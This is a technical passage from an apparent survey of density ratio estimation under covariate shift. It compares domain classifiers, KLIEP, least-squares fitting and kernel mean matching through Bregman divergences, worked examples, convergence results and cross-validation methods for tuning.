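A loss for probability estimates is strictly proper if its expected value is smallest only at the true probability. Log loss, squared error and the exponential loss used in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost all qualify. With enough data and a rich enough set of functions, minimising any of them leads to the true q(x) and therefore to w(x).

This argument concerns the limit, and Menon and Ong ask whether a nearly correct probability could still produce a very poor ratio, given how strongly the odds magnify errors. They prove that the damage is controlled on average. For equal class sizes, the classifier's expected loss exceeds the minimum by exactly

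½ E_tr[B(w(x), ŵ(x))],

where B is a Bregman divergence, a measure of discrepancy that depends on the loss and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. As the excess loss shrinks to zero, so does this average discrepancy between the true and estimated weights. The average is over training inputs, as in least-squares fitting. Losses differ in how heavily they penalise errors in large weights, so the choice between them matters in finite samples.

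Adil and Błasiok obtain a related guarantee for log loss. If the excess loss is small, the estimated odds correspond to the ratio of two densities that are each close to the true ones. The odds can then be truncated and used as weights for estimating a deployment mean. The guarantee is quantitatively weak because the number of samples in one of their bounds grows as the eighth power of 1/a, where a is the required accuracy. Halving the error could therefore take 256 times as much data, although the true requirement may be far lower.

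*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) proves that estimators like these, which minimise a Bregman divergence, can come within logarithmic factors of the best possible worst-case error even when the ratio has no upper bound and no positive lower bound. In that case, how often very large ratios occur determines how well the weights control the error in deployment.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models the log odds as a linear function of features ψ(x), so its estimate of the ratio is

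ŵ(x) = (n_tr/n_te) exp(b + βᵀψ(x)).

Logistic regression is correctly specified exactly when log w(x) is linear in the features, apart from a constant. For the Gaussian pair, log w(x) = x − 1/2, so with equal sample sizes the correct slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.5. With five times as many deployment inputs as training inputs, the intercept rises to 1.11 and the slope stays at 1, because class sizes affect only the intercept. Adil and Błasiok note that logistic regression gives the right form whenever both densities belong to the same exponential family and the features are the ones that define it.

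If the training and deployment inputs are normally distributed with different variances, logistic regression needs a squared term to fit the log density ratio. In the earlier KLIEP simulation, the deployment inputs had a higher mean than the training inputs and half their standard deviation, which makes the log ratio −6x² + 28x − 29.3. The ratio peaks at about 29 near x = 2.33 and falls to 2 at x = 3. Weights from logistic regression on x alone can only increase or only decrease with x, so here the largest training input gets the largest weight, however much data there is. Adding x² as a feature lets the model fit the true ratio.

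Users who don't know the right features can use Gaussian kernels, as Sugiyama and colleagues did in their comparisons. Sugiyama and colleagues also mention that the problem is ordinary supervised classification, so ordinary cross-validation can choose the kernel width or the penalty. This practical advantage applies to domain classifiers in general.

A penalty on the coefficients makes the weights more equal. If it reduces the slope in the Gaussian pair from 1 to 0.8, the normalised weight at x = 3 falls from 12.2 to 8.0.

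### Trees and neural networks

Tree-based classifiers find interactions and thresholds without hand-made features. Their estimated ratio is a step function, so it stays flat beyond the outermost split even if the true ratio keeps growing. Tree ensembles also produce poor probabilities, in ways that differ by type. For example, if a random forest of 500 trees estimates q(x) by the share of trees that vote for deployment, the largest finite odds are 499, and a unanimous vote for deployment gives an infinite weight. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), which applies weighting to anomaly detection with little data, suggests a random forest as the domain classifier and clips the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles.

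Boosted trees add up many small trees into a score s(x). The odds are exp(s) if the trees were trained with log loss and exp(2s) if they were trained with AdaBoost's exponential loss. Using exp(s) for an AdaBoost score gives the square root of the odds, which would turn a weight of 19 into 4.4. Boosting for too many rounds with either loss pushes the estimated probabilities towards 0 and 1.

Neural networks can also become overconfident, because once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its log loss by making every score more extreme. Stopping training early limits this. Malmir and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and train it for only four passes over the data, compared with 30 for the model that predicts clicks. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats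 a two-layer logistic classifier as accurate enough when its inputs are features from a larger network.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration keeps the classifier's scores but learns a new conversion from scores to probabilities, using inputs that the classifier did not learn from and their sample labels. Three versions are common:

- Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number T. If a network reports 0.997 where the correct probability is 0.95, its odds are about 332 instead of 19, and a T of about 1.97 corrects them.
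- Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the score, so it adjusts an intercept as well as a slope. In the Gaussian pair it would undo the penalty that reduced the slope to 0.8.
- Isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing step function. It is more flexible but needs more data, and it reports a probability of 1 if the highest scores in the calibration data all belong to deployment inputs.

All three have few training inputs to work with where the weights are largest. Among 100 pooled inputs with a true probability of 0.95, only about five come from training. The estimated weight is 32 if the sample happens to contain three, and 13 if it contains seven. Estimating a weight of 19 to within about 10% takes roughly 2,100 pooled inputs with similar scores, about 100 of them from training.

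Recalibration also cannot restore information that the score lacks. A classifier that gives every input a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when the samples are equal in size, but all its weights are 1. In general, a calibrated classifier gives each training input a weight equal to the average of w(x) over all training inputs with the same score. The weighted loss is correct only if, among inputs with the same score, the loss is unrelated to w(x). In the two-group example, the constant classifier leaves the estimated error rate at 16% instead of 25%.

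Malmir and colleagues tested both kinds of fault in 350 simulated trials. They removed temperature scaling in one version and, in others, hid some or all of the three features that describe an ad. The last two columns of the table show how often a click model trained with the resulting weights picked the best of up to six candidate systems, and the average error in its estimates of the systems' click rates. The table gives the effective sample size as a share of the actual sample size.

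| Domain classifier | Rank correlation with the true ratio | Effective sample size | Best system chosen | Error in click rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With temperature scaling | 0.47 | 0.59 | 90% | 2.16% |
| Without temperature scaling | 0.47 | 0.58 | 90% | 2.47% |
| One ad feature hidden | 0.37 | 0.69 | 86% | 2.52% |
| Two ad features hidden | 0.24 | 0.81 | 83% | 3.09% |
| All ad features hidden | Undefined | 1.00 | 84% | 3.43% |

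Removing temperature scaling had little effect. The error rose slightly for this click model but fell slightly for three of the other four weighted estimators in the study. A small network trained so briefly may not have been overconfident, so larger classifiers may still need recalibration.

Hiding features did more harm. The effective sample size rose as the weights became less accurate, because a classifier that cannot distinguish the systems gives nearly equal weights. A high effective sample size is therefore a good sign only if the classifier has access to the features that differ. The classifier's log loss on held-out inputs worsened from 1.71 to 1.91, but log loss alone cannot distinguish missing features from populations that really are similar.

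The first row also shows that inaccurate weights can still be useful. Even with all the features, the estimated ratios had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the true ones, yet the weighted model outperformed an unweighted one when overlap was low or moderate.

### Perfectly separable samples

Suppose every training input is below 2 and every deployment input is above 3. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution, because a steeper slope always improves the fit. As the slope grows, the predicted probability of deployment approaches zero at every training input, and so does every weight. Normalising divides the weights by their tiny average, which makes them look usable. If the two largest training inputs are 1.9 and 1.7, the first gets 7 times the weight of the second at a slope of 10 and 22,000 times at a slope of 50. The slope depends on the penalty or on when the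 optimiser stopped, so the weights reflect those settings rather than the density ratio.

Held-out predictions help identify why a classifier separates the two samples almost perfectly. With many features, a classifier can often do this by chance, even if the populations are identical. Its accuracy on held-out inputs is then near 50%, but its probabilities may still be extreme. A training input with a mistaken probability of 0.999 gets a weight of 999. Stronger regularisation or fewer features can fix this. If held-out accuracy is also close to 100%, the populations hardly overlap, and neither recalibration nor a better classifier will supply the missing training examples. You et al. consider this lack of overlap likely for raw images and text, and warn that the weights can grow to infinity.

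Partial separation is harder to notice, because users compute weights only at training inputs. In the earlier case where 10% of the deployment inputs form a distant cluster, a good classifier gives the cluster's inputs probabilities near 1 but gives no training input a large weight. As with uLSIF, the weights then average about 0.9 instead of 1, and normalising them hides the shortfall. Predicting q(x) for held-out deployment inputs reveals the cluster.

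Malmir and colleagues use such predictions to decide whether to trust an estimate. They calculate the share of a new system's inputs for which the classifier gives the current system a probability below 0.1. In their simulations, this share averaged 43% when overlap was low and 12% when it was high. Their error bound includes a term for these inputs that does not shrink with more data from the current system, and they recommend a live experiment when the share is large. The share is only an estimate, though, and it differed from the true value by 0.16 on average, even for the classifier with all the features.

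Clipping keeps a few extreme weights from dominating, but it also removes part of the correction. If we clip the true weights of the Gaussian pair at their 95th percentile over the training inputs, the largest weight is 3.1. Training inputs above 1.64 then represent about 16% of the deployment population, although 26% of that population is above 1.64.

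## How the objectives are related and what each gets right

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, derive the losses of KLIEP, least-squares fitting and logistic regression from one formula. The losses differ in how heavily they penalize errors at small and large values of the ratio. This difference affects the fitted weights whenever the model cannot represent the true ratio, and their precision even when it can.

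### One formula for three losses

Let f be a strictly convex function, meaning that its graph always lies above its tangents except where they touch. The Bregman divergence from the true ratio w to an estimate ŵ is

B_f(w, ŵ) = f(w) − f(ŵ) − f′(ŵ)(w − ŵ).

This is the height of the curve at w above the tangent drawn at ŵ.

Now average the divergence over the training inputs. As in the derivation of LSIF, f(w) drops out and the reweighting identity turns the training average of f′(ŵ)w into the deployment average of f′(ŵ). What remains is

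J_f = E_tr[f′(ŵ)ŵ − f(ŵ)] − E_te[f′(ŵ)],

which the two samples can estimate for any choice of f. Three choices give the familiar losses, apart from constants:

| Method | f(t) | Loss at a training input | Loss at a deployment input | f″(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | ½(t − 1)² | ½ŵ² | −ŵ | 1 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | ŵ | −log ŵ | 1/t |
| Logistic regression | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | log(1 + ŵ) | −log(ŵ/(1 + ŵ)) | 1/(t(1 + t)) |

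The KLIEP row shows the version that subtracts the average training weight. Requiring that average to be 1 gives the original method. In the last row, ŵ/(1 + ŵ) is the classifier's probability q when the samples are the same size, so the two losses are the usual log loss.

### How much an error counts

The last column of the table shows where each loss demands accuracy. Menon and Ong use the fact that a Bregman divergence is an integral over the values between the truth and the estimate:

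B_f(w, ŵ) = ∫ |w − t| f″(t) dt, for t between w and ŵ.

The penalty for a small error δ is therefore about ½f″(w)δ². Least squares penalizes an error of 0.1 equally at every ratio. KLIEP penalizes it an eighth as much at a ratio of 4 as at a ratio of 0.5, and logistic regression about a twenty-seventh as much.

The comparison changes if we measure errors as percentages. Least squares penalizes a 10% error 64 times as much at a ratio of 4 as at a ratio of 0.5. The factor is 8 for KLIEP and 2.4 for logistic regression. At large ratios, logistic regression penalizes equal percentage errors nearly equally.

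Menon and Ong also show that KLIEP and least squares are themselves losses for estimating class probabilities. If we write ŵ as q/(1 − q), least squares charges −q/(1 − q) for a deployment input and half the square of q/(1 − q) for a training input. Both this loss and KLIEP's are strictly proper. In general, a loss that gives weight v(c) to errors around a probability c gives weight

v(t/(1 + t)) / (1 + t)³

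to errors around a ratio t. The cubed denominator explains why ordinary classification losses emphasise small ratios. Squared error on the probability has a constant v, so its weight at a ratio of 4 is only 1/125 of its weight near zero.

To test this account, Menon and Ong built three losses that gave 100 times more weight to ratios near 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively. They used each loss to fit the same linear model to 50,000 inputs from each of two distributions. Each fit was most accurate around the ratio its loss emphasised.

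### A model that cannot fit the ratio

Suppose the input x takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in training and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in deployment. The true ratios are 0.5, 1 and 4. Every method uses the model ŵ(x) = exp(a + bx), which multiplies the weight by the same factor each time x increases by 1. The true ratio first doubles and then quadruples, so no choice of a and b fits it exactly.

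The table gives the fits with unlimited data and equal class sizes. The last three columns show the training average of each method's divergence. The least-squares divergence is doubled so that it equals the ordinary squared error.

| Method | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Squared error | KLIEP's divergence | Logistic divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
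| Least squares | 0.35 | 1.18 | 3.92 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| KLIEP | 0.44 | 1.26 | 3.62 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.0061 |
| Logistic regression | 0.46 | 1.24 | 3.32 | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.0055 |

Least squares comes closest to the largest weight but has a 29% error in the smallest. Logistic regression comes closest to the smallest weight but is less accurate on the largest. Each method necessarily scores best on the objective it minimizes. The average absolute error, which appears in Feng and Tian's bound on the extra deployment loss, is nearly the same for all three methods, at 0.15 for least squares and KLIEP and 0.16 for logistic regression.

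A condition that Sugiyama and colleagues derive shows what each fit gets exactly right. At the minimum, for each parameter of the model, the weighted training average of a certain function equals its deployment average. That function is f″(ŵ) times the derivative of ŵ with respect to the parameter. For the slope b, the derivative is ŵx, so:

- KLIEP matches the average of x itself.
- Least squares matches the average of ŵ(x)x, which large weights dominate.
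- Logistic regression matches the average of x/(1 + ŵ(x)), which reduces the influence of inputs with large weights.

KLIEP is therefore exact here for any loss that changes linearly with x. Suppose a fixed classifier errs on 10%, 25% and 40% of inputs at the three values, so its deployment error is 26.5%. KLIEP's weights give 26.5%, while after normalisation least squares gives 27.8% and logistic regression 25.8%. The best objective for fitting a misspecified ratio model depends on what the user will average with the weights. If the error rates are instead 10%, 10% and 40%, the deployment error is 22%, and least squares is closest at 22.3%, compared with 20.8% for KLIEP and 20.2% for logistic regression.

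These matching properties depend on the model as well as the loss. If the model is a weighted sum of kernels, its derivative with respect to each coefficient is the corresponding kernel, so unpenalised least squares is the objective that matches the kernels' averages.

Class sizes also affect the weights from a misspecified domain classifier. If ρ = n_te/n_tr, ordinary log loss on the pooled sample weights errors in proportion to 1/(t(1 + ρt)). With ten times as many training inputs as deployment inputs, logistic regression in this example gives a weight of 3.55 at x = 2, close to KLIEP's 3.62. With ten times as many deployment inputs as training inputs, it gives 3.16. The correction factor n_tr/n_te does not remove this difference, because it adjusts only the intercept and the slope has also changed.

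### In what sense kernel mean matching belongs

No choice of f produces KMM's objective. If e(x) = ŵ(x) − w(x) is the error at x, the squared distance between the RKHS means is the average of

e(x) e(x̃) K(x, x̃)

over independent pairs of training inputs x and x̃. A Bregman divergence adds up a non-negative penalty at each input separately, whereas here errors of opposite sign at neighbouring inputs can cancel.

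KMM belongs to the family because, in one special case, its solution matches that of uLSIF. Sugiyama and colleagues consider uLSIF with a kernel centred on every training input and no penalty. In the notation used for KMM, its coefficients are K⁻²κ, so its weights at the training inputs are K⁻¹κ, which are also the KMM weights when no constraint binds. The model has as many coefficients as training inputs and can produce any set of weights at those inputs, so the same weights can minimise both a pointwise criterion and a smoothed one.

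The objectives generally stop agreeing when the model is smaller. In the three-value example, with a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise, KMM minimises the sum of p_tr(x)²e(x)², while least squares minimises the sum of p_tr(x)e(x)². Squaring the probabilities makes rare training inputs count for less, and KMM's fitted weights are 0.41, 1.23 and 3.65. A different kernel would give different weights.

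### Losses that favour large ratios

The largest weights influence a weighted average most, so a loss that fits them closely seems attractive. Menon and Ong cite a result by Cortes and colleagues that bounds the extra error of a kernel-based learner by the squared error of its weights. They take this as an argument for least squares, which emphasizes all ratio values equally. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) also examines the choice of classification loss for this task.

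One way to change the emphasis is the power family of Sugiyama and colleagues,

f(t) = (t^(1+ν) − t)/ν, with ν > 0.

Least squares and KLIEP both belong to a family of Bregman divergences generated by convex functions whose second derivative is proportional to t^(ν−1), where t is the density ratio. Setting ν = 1 gives least squares, and letting ν approach zero gives KLIEP. Values above 1 emphasise large ratios more than least squares does, but the problem is then no longer convex when the ratio is modelled as a weighted sum of kernels.

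Sugiyama and colleagues proposed this family to limit the influence of outliers. For a kernel model, each deployment input's influence on the gradient is proportional to f″(ŵ). Under KLIEP, an input where the current estimate is 0.01 has 100 times the influence of one where it is 1. Under least squares, the two have equal influence, and with ν = 2 the first has a hundredth of the second's.

In one simulation, the true ratio had a high peak and a lower one. As ν rose from 0 to 3, the estimates increasingly fitted only the high peak. This is an advantage if the deployment inputs under the low peak are errors in the data, but not if they are a real part of the population.

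A second simulation replaced up to 30% of one sample with outliers and used KLIEP's divergence to score the estimates on clean data. KLIEP was more accurate when there were few outliers, but its error grew rapidly as their share rose, especially when they were in the deployment sample. uLSIF's error grew more slowly but varied more between runs. Sugiyama and colleagues attribute this variation to a smaller effective number of samples and describe it as a common drawback of robust methods.

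Menon and Ong separate the choice of f from the choice of model. Their "canonical" version of least squares keeps the uniform emphasis but sets ŵ = √(2v + 1) − 1, where v is a linear function of the features. This keeps the problem convex and limits how steeply the loss can change with v. They also construct a convex loss with the same emphasis as ν = 2.

They then compared losses on two covariate-shift problems, averaging over 25 random draws. The first was a regression with one input variable and 200 inputs in each sample. For the second, they reduced 30,000 word features to 100, trained a sentiment model on 3,000 book reviews, and applied it to electronics reviews. The regression column shows squared error divided by the variance of the outputs, and the review column shows the share of positive-negative pairs the model ranked in the wrong order.

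| Loss used for the weights | Emphasis f″(t), up to a constant | Regression error | Review ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | – | 1.27 | 15.8% |
| ν = 2, convex version | t | 1.11 | 15.4% |
| Least squares, non-negative | 1 | 0.77 | 15.0% |
| Least squares, clipped afterwards | 1 | 0.70 | 13.7% |
| Canonical least squares | 1 | 0.80 | 15.2% |
| KLIEP | 1/t | 0.69 | 15.0% |
| Logistic | 1/(t(1 + t)) | 0.69 | 13.2% |
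| Squared error on the probability | 1/(1 + t)³ | 0.68 | 13.1% |
| Exponential | 1/t^(3/2) | 0.67 | 20.2% |

Emphasising large ratios did not help in either problem. In the regression problem, the two versions of least squares, which have different constraints, differed from each other more than KLIEP differed from logistic regression, so implementation matters as well as emphasis. The test is limited because the true ratio in the regression problem never exceeds about 3.6, which leaves little to gain from accuracy at large values. Menon and Ong also used one fixed penalty for all the losses, although the same penalty can restrict one loss much more than another.

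### Precision when the model is right

If the model contains the true ratio, all the losses recover it with unlimited data, and they differ only in how much their estimates vary between samples. *Theoretical Analysis of Density Ratio Estimation* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama, 2010) compares three parametric approaches: estimating the two densities separately, logistic regression, and fitting the ratio by KL divergence, as KLIEP does. When both densities are known to belong to the exponential family, separate estimation is the most accurate and KL fitting the least. Sugiyama and colleagues also cite a proof by Qin that logistic regression has the smallest large-sample variance in a broad class of estimators when its model is correct and includes a constant.

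The Gaussian pair, for which the model exp(a + bx) is correct, shows how large these differences are. If each sample has n inputs, the standard formula for estimators that minimise an average loss gives the large-sample variances below.

| Estimator of the slope | Variance | Inputs needed relative to separate means |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of the two sample means | 2.0/n | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 3.0/n | 1.5 |
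| KLIEP | 6.4/n | 3.2 |
| Least squares | 278/n | 139 |

The order follows how much each objective emphasizes large ratios. Least squares depends most on the few training inputs with very large weights, and whether a sample contains any of them is largely chance. This problem is unusually severe for the Gaussian pair because its ratio is unbounded. The result in the first row also assumes that both distributions are known to be normal with variance 1, which is far more than users usually know.

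Kanamori and colleagues prove that KL fitting becomes the most accurate of the three once the model is wrong. They conclude that it is the most promising choice in practice, where an exact model is rarely available. This conclusion may not extend to other measures of accuracy. In the three-value example, KLIEP is the most accurate in KL divergence, which it minimises by design, but comes second on both of the other measures.

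### Why the published guarantees do not give a ranking

Convergence theorems bound different quantities under different assumptions, so they don't offer a more neutral comparison. In the table, n is the size of the smaller sample unless a subscript indicates otherwise, d is the number of input variables, and γ measures model complexity.

| Result | Main assumptions | What the result controls | Rate |
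|---|---|---|---|
| KMM, Huang and colleagues | Ratio has an upper limit | Distance between the two RKHS means | n^(−1/2) |
| KMM, Yu and Szepesvári | Ratio has an upper limit; expected output lies in the RKHS | Error of one weighted average | n^(−1/2) |
| FIRE, Que and Belkin | Bounded densities; smooth ratio; large deployment sample | Mean squared error of the ratio | n_tr^(−1/(3.5 + d/2)) |
| KLIEP, Sugiyama and colleagues | Ratio lies between two positive constants; γ < 2 | Hellinger distance | n^(−1/(2+γ)), plus approximation error |
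| uLSIF with fixed kernels, Kanamori and colleagues | n_te grows faster than n_tr² | Expected J above its value with unlimited data and the same penalty | 1/n_tr |
| KuLSIF, Kanamori and colleagues | Ratio lies in the RKHS; γ < 2 | Root mean squared error of the ratio | Almost n^(−1/(2+γ)) |
| Truncated relative ratio, Liu and colleagues | Relative ratio in the RKHS with smoothness s; finite m-th moment of the ratio, m > 4 | Root mean squared error of the ratio | n^(−(s/(2s+1))(1 − 4/m)) |
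| Logistic regression, Qin | Log ratio is linear in the features | Standard errors of the coefficients | n^(−1/2) |
| Any strictly proper loss, Menon and Ong | Equal class sizes; smooth loss | Average Bregman divergence | Proportional to the excess loss |

The n^(−1/2) rate in the first row does not imply that any individual weight is accurate, even though it looks better than the rate for FIRE. The rates for KLIEP and KuLSIF look almost identical, but they are for different error measures, and converting one into the other can give a much weaker guarantee. If neither the true nor the estimated ratio exceeds M, the root mean squared error is at most 2√M times the Hellinger distance. With M = 100, a Hellinger distance of 0.05 guarantees only that the root mean squared error is at most 1.

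Two analyses of nearly the same estimator can also give different rates. Kanamori and colleagues' rate for KuLSIF with a Gaussian kernel is close to n^(−1/2). Liu and colleagues can use the same estimator for the relative ratio, but their rate is n^(−1/4) if they assume only that this ratio lies in the RKHS (s = ½). Their theorem covers kernels in general and does not use the Gaussian kernel's low complexity. They expect that finer measures of complexity could improve their rates.

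Their analysis also shows that the form of regularisation can limit the guaranteed rate. With KuLSIF's penalty, a smoothness index s above 1 does not improve the rate for the relative ratio beyond n^(−1/3). Stopping a gradient method early removes this limit, as does discarding the directions in the RKHS in which the inputs vary least. With either method, the rate approaches n^(−1/2) as s grows. Users do not know s, so they cannot tell from the theorem which form will do better on a particular data set.

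When Sugiyama and colleagues reviewed the field in 2010, methods that estimate the density ratio directly had done better in experiments than dividing one nonparametric density estimate by another, but there was still no general proof that they were better.

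## Tuning the estimator and checking its weights

Every estimator has settings the user must choose, such as a kernel width σ or the strength λ of a penalty. Under covariate shift, the user can't choose them as in ordinary supervised learning, by keeping the setting whose final model makes the fewest errors on held-out examples, because the held-out examples with labels come from the training population.

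### Why the final model's error cannot choose the weights

Suppose a user trains a predictor with each candidate set of weights and compares the predictors' errors on held-out training examples. If those errors are unweighted, the comparison tends to favour the candidate closest to equal weights, because a predictor trained without weights is fitted to the same population as the held-out examples. Weighting the errors by the correct weights would remove this bias, but the user does not yet know those weights.

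Letting each candidate supply its own weights can be even worse. Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and the training sample has 80 inputs from A and 20 from B. The deployment population is half A and half B, so the true ratios are 0.625 and 2.5, which give the correct deployment error of 25%. Weights of 1.25 in A and zero in B also average 1, but they give an error of 10%. Picking the weights with the lowest error would therefore discard group B.

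Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that users have to tune the ratio estimator on inputs alone, before training the predictor. Once the weights are fixed, weighted cross-validation can choose the predictor's settings. In their one-dimensional simulation, they used it to choose the order of a polynomial regression. The weighted score roughly followed the true deployment error, while the unweighted score was biased.

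*Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) notes that the weighted score is unbiased for any loss but can have high variance. Sugiyama and colleagues suggest making the weights slightly more equal for this step, which reduces the variance but adds another setting to choose.

### Held-out scores for the ratio

KLIEP, uLSIF and domain classifiers each optimise an objective that users can calculate without knowing the true ratio. Users can therefore choose each method's settings by calculating the same objective on held-out inputs.

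| Method | Settings | Held-out score | Inputs held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | Kernel width | Average of log ŵ over deployment inputs; higher is better | Folds of the deployment sample |
| uLSIF | Kernel width, λ | J; lower is better | One training input and one deployment input at a time |
| Domain classifier | Penalty, features, tree depth, training time | Log loss; lower is better | Folds of both samples |
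| KMM | Kernel width, B, ε | None in its original form | None |

For KLIEP, Sugiyama and colleagues use likelihood cross-validation. They divide the deployment inputs into folds, fit the ratio to all but one fold together with all the training inputs, and average log ŵ(x′) over the remaining fold. They repeat this for each fold and choose the kernel width with the highest overall average. In one sentence they write that the chosen model should minimise this score, but this is a slip, since they set out to maximise J in the same passage.

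Splitting only the deployment sample helps when training inputs are scarce and deployment inputs are plentiful, but every fit then uses the same training inputs to normalise the weights. Suppose a small region contains 1% of the training population and 5% of the deployment population, so the true ratio there is 5. A training sample of 100 misses the region entirely with probability 37%. A narrow kernel in that region then adds almost nothing to the average weight over the training sample, so the constraint on that average barely limits the kernel's coefficient, which can become enormous. Held-out deployment inputs in the region also get enormous ratios, which raises the score. Users can detect this problem by holding out some training inputs as well and checking whether the fitted function averages about 1 on them.

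In density estimation, likelihood cross-validation can fail to find the right answer under some conditions, even with unlimited data. Sugiyama and colleagues also leave open whether the same is true for density ratios.

### The exact leave-one-out score for uLSIF

Kanamori and colleagues tune uLSIF by leaving out one training input x_i and one deployment input x′_i at a time. If ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the estimate fitted without this pair, the score is

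(1/n_tr) Σ_i [½ ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾(x_i)² − ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾(x′_i)].

This version assumes that there are fewer training inputs than deployment inputs. The extra deployment inputs are then in every fit.

Calculating the score directly would require a separate fit for every pair. A matrix identity avoids this. Apart from a change of scale, removing x_i subtracts a single matrix of the form uuᵀ from H, and removing x′_i changes only h. The Sherman-Woodbury-Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such a change:

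(A + uvᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹uvᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + vᵀA⁻¹u).

One inverse therefore gives all the leave-one-out fits exactly for a given kernel width and λ. With 200 training inputs and a grid of nine widths and nine values of λ, the search takes 81 inverses instead of 16,200. Kanamori and colleagues search such a grid with at most 100 kernel centres.

Cross-validation for LSIF divides both samples into folds and calculates J on each held-out fold. In simulations, this score was inaccurate when λ and the kernel width were both small, because numerical errors built up along the regularisation path.

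The leave-one-out score for uLSIF is less stable than one would expect from the number of deployment inputs. With 200 training inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs, only 200 of the deployment inputs are ever held out. Shuffling the deployment sample and repeating the search shows whether the chosen settings depend on which 200 are held out.

### What the kernel width does in one dimension

Both papers illustrate tuning with the KLIEP simulation described earlier, in which the 200 training inputs come from N(1, 0.5²) and the 1,000 deployment inputs from N(2, 0.25²). The true ratio is

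w(x) = 28.8 exp(−6(x − 2.33)²).

This is a multiple of a Gaussian kernel with centre 2.33 and width 0.29. Kanamori and colleagues fitted uLSIF with λ = 0.2 and several kernel widths. A width of 0.1 made the estimate too spiky, and a width of 1.0 flattened the peak. Leave-one-out cross-validation selected 0.3, almost exactly the width of the true ratio. With the width fixed at 0.3, it selected λ = 0.09.

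The spikes appear because only about five of the 200 training inputs lie above 2, although half of the deployment inputs do. Narrow kernels leave gaps between these few inputs. The estimate can rise steeply in a gap because the fit penalises large values only at training inputs.

A wide kernel has the opposite problem, which is easiest to calculate for KLIEP. Suppose the training sample is large and no kernel centre lies above 2.8, about where the largest of 1,000 deployment inputs falls. With a kernel width of 1, the KLIEP estimate at x = 2.33 cannot exceed 3.7, although the true ratio there is 28.8. More deployment data would hardly help, because the kernels change too slowly with x to form a narrow peak.

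This example favours cross-validation because a single kernel width suits the whole ratio. If the ratio had one narrow peak and one broad one, any single width would be a compromise. Kanamori and colleagues also rescaled their plotted curves to equal areas, so the plots show errors in shape but not the overall shrinkage that λ causes.

### Domain classifiers and comparisons between methods

Users can tune a domain classifier like any other classifier, provided they compare models by held-out log loss rather than accuracy. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* reports that the ratio estimated by logistic regression depends strongly on the amount of regularisation, and uses cross-validation to set that amount. Log loss changes little when the largest weights are wrong, so calibration needs a separate check.

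These scores can't be compared across methods. A KLIEP score and a log loss, for example, measure different errors on different scales. Choosing between methods requires calculating the same criterion for all of them on the same held-out inputs. The least-squares objective that uLSIF minimises can serve as this criterion for any method that returns a function.

*Photo-z Estimation* (2016), a study of how to estimate the distances of galaxies, compares six ratio estimators, including KLIEP and uLSIF, by a single loss. It fits each estimator on one part of the data, chooses its settings on a second and measures its final performance on a third. A single loss favours methods that minimise a similar objective, so the comparison is not neutral.

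### Settings for kernel mean matching

KMM has no such score, because it returns weights only for the training inputs it was fitted to. Its objective cannot be used to choose the kernel width either. As the kernel widens, all its values approach 1, so the distance between the two means approaches zero for any weights that average 1. Choosing the width that minimises this distance would therefore favour a kernel that cannot distinguish between inputs.

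The most common rule sets σ to the median distance between sample points. Kanamori and colleagues see no strong justification for this rule, and they attribute KMM's poor results in their simulations to an unsuitable width. The simulations shift the first coordinate of a standard normal distribution by 1 and leave the others unchanged. In one dimension, the median distance between two training inputs is 0.95, and two inputs that differ by 1 have a kernel value of 0.58. In 20 dimensions, the 19 unshifted coordinates raise the median distance to 6.2. Two inputs that differ by 1 in the first coordinate alone then have a kernel value of 0.99, close to the value of 1 for identical inputs.

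Other rules have similar weaknesses:

- *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) uses Silverman's rule, a formula for choosing the width in density estimation. It takes no account of how the two samples differ.
- *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) uses the average distance from training inputs to their five nearest deployment inputs. This does depend on both samples, but a few isolated training inputs can make the width much larger. The paper applies the same rule to KLIEP, although KLIEP can be tuned by its held-out likelihood.

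For the other two settings, Sugiyama and colleagues and Kanamori and colleagues follow Huang and colleagues in using B = 1000 and

ε = (√n_tr − 1)/√n_tr.

These values barely restrict the weights. With 100 training inputs, ε is 0.9, so the average weight can be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9. The weights then add up to at most 190, so none can reach the upper limit of B = 1000. That limit has no effect for any training sample of up to 511 inputs. As the sample grows, ε approaches 1, but it should shrink, because the average of the true weights gets closer to 1.

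A more useful approach is to choose B as the largest weight any single example should have, then set ε to B/(2√n_tr), which is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the average weight. With B = 20 and 10,000 training inputs, this gives ε = 0.1. If many weights end up equal to B, the choice of B is determining the result, and the user should check how the result changes with a larger B.

### Cross-density validation

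Que and Belkin propose a score that doesn't depend on the objective of any particular estimator. By the reweighting identity, the weighted training average of any function u(x) should equal its deployment average. They choose F test functions u_1, ..., u_F and calculate, on held-out inputs from both samples,

(1/F) Σ_l [(1/n_tr) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) u_l(x_i) − (1/n_te) Σ_j u_l(x′_j)]²,

where n_tr and n_te now count only the held-out inputs. Lower is better. They use five-fold cross-validation and try ten kernel widths, each twice the previous one, starting from the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours.

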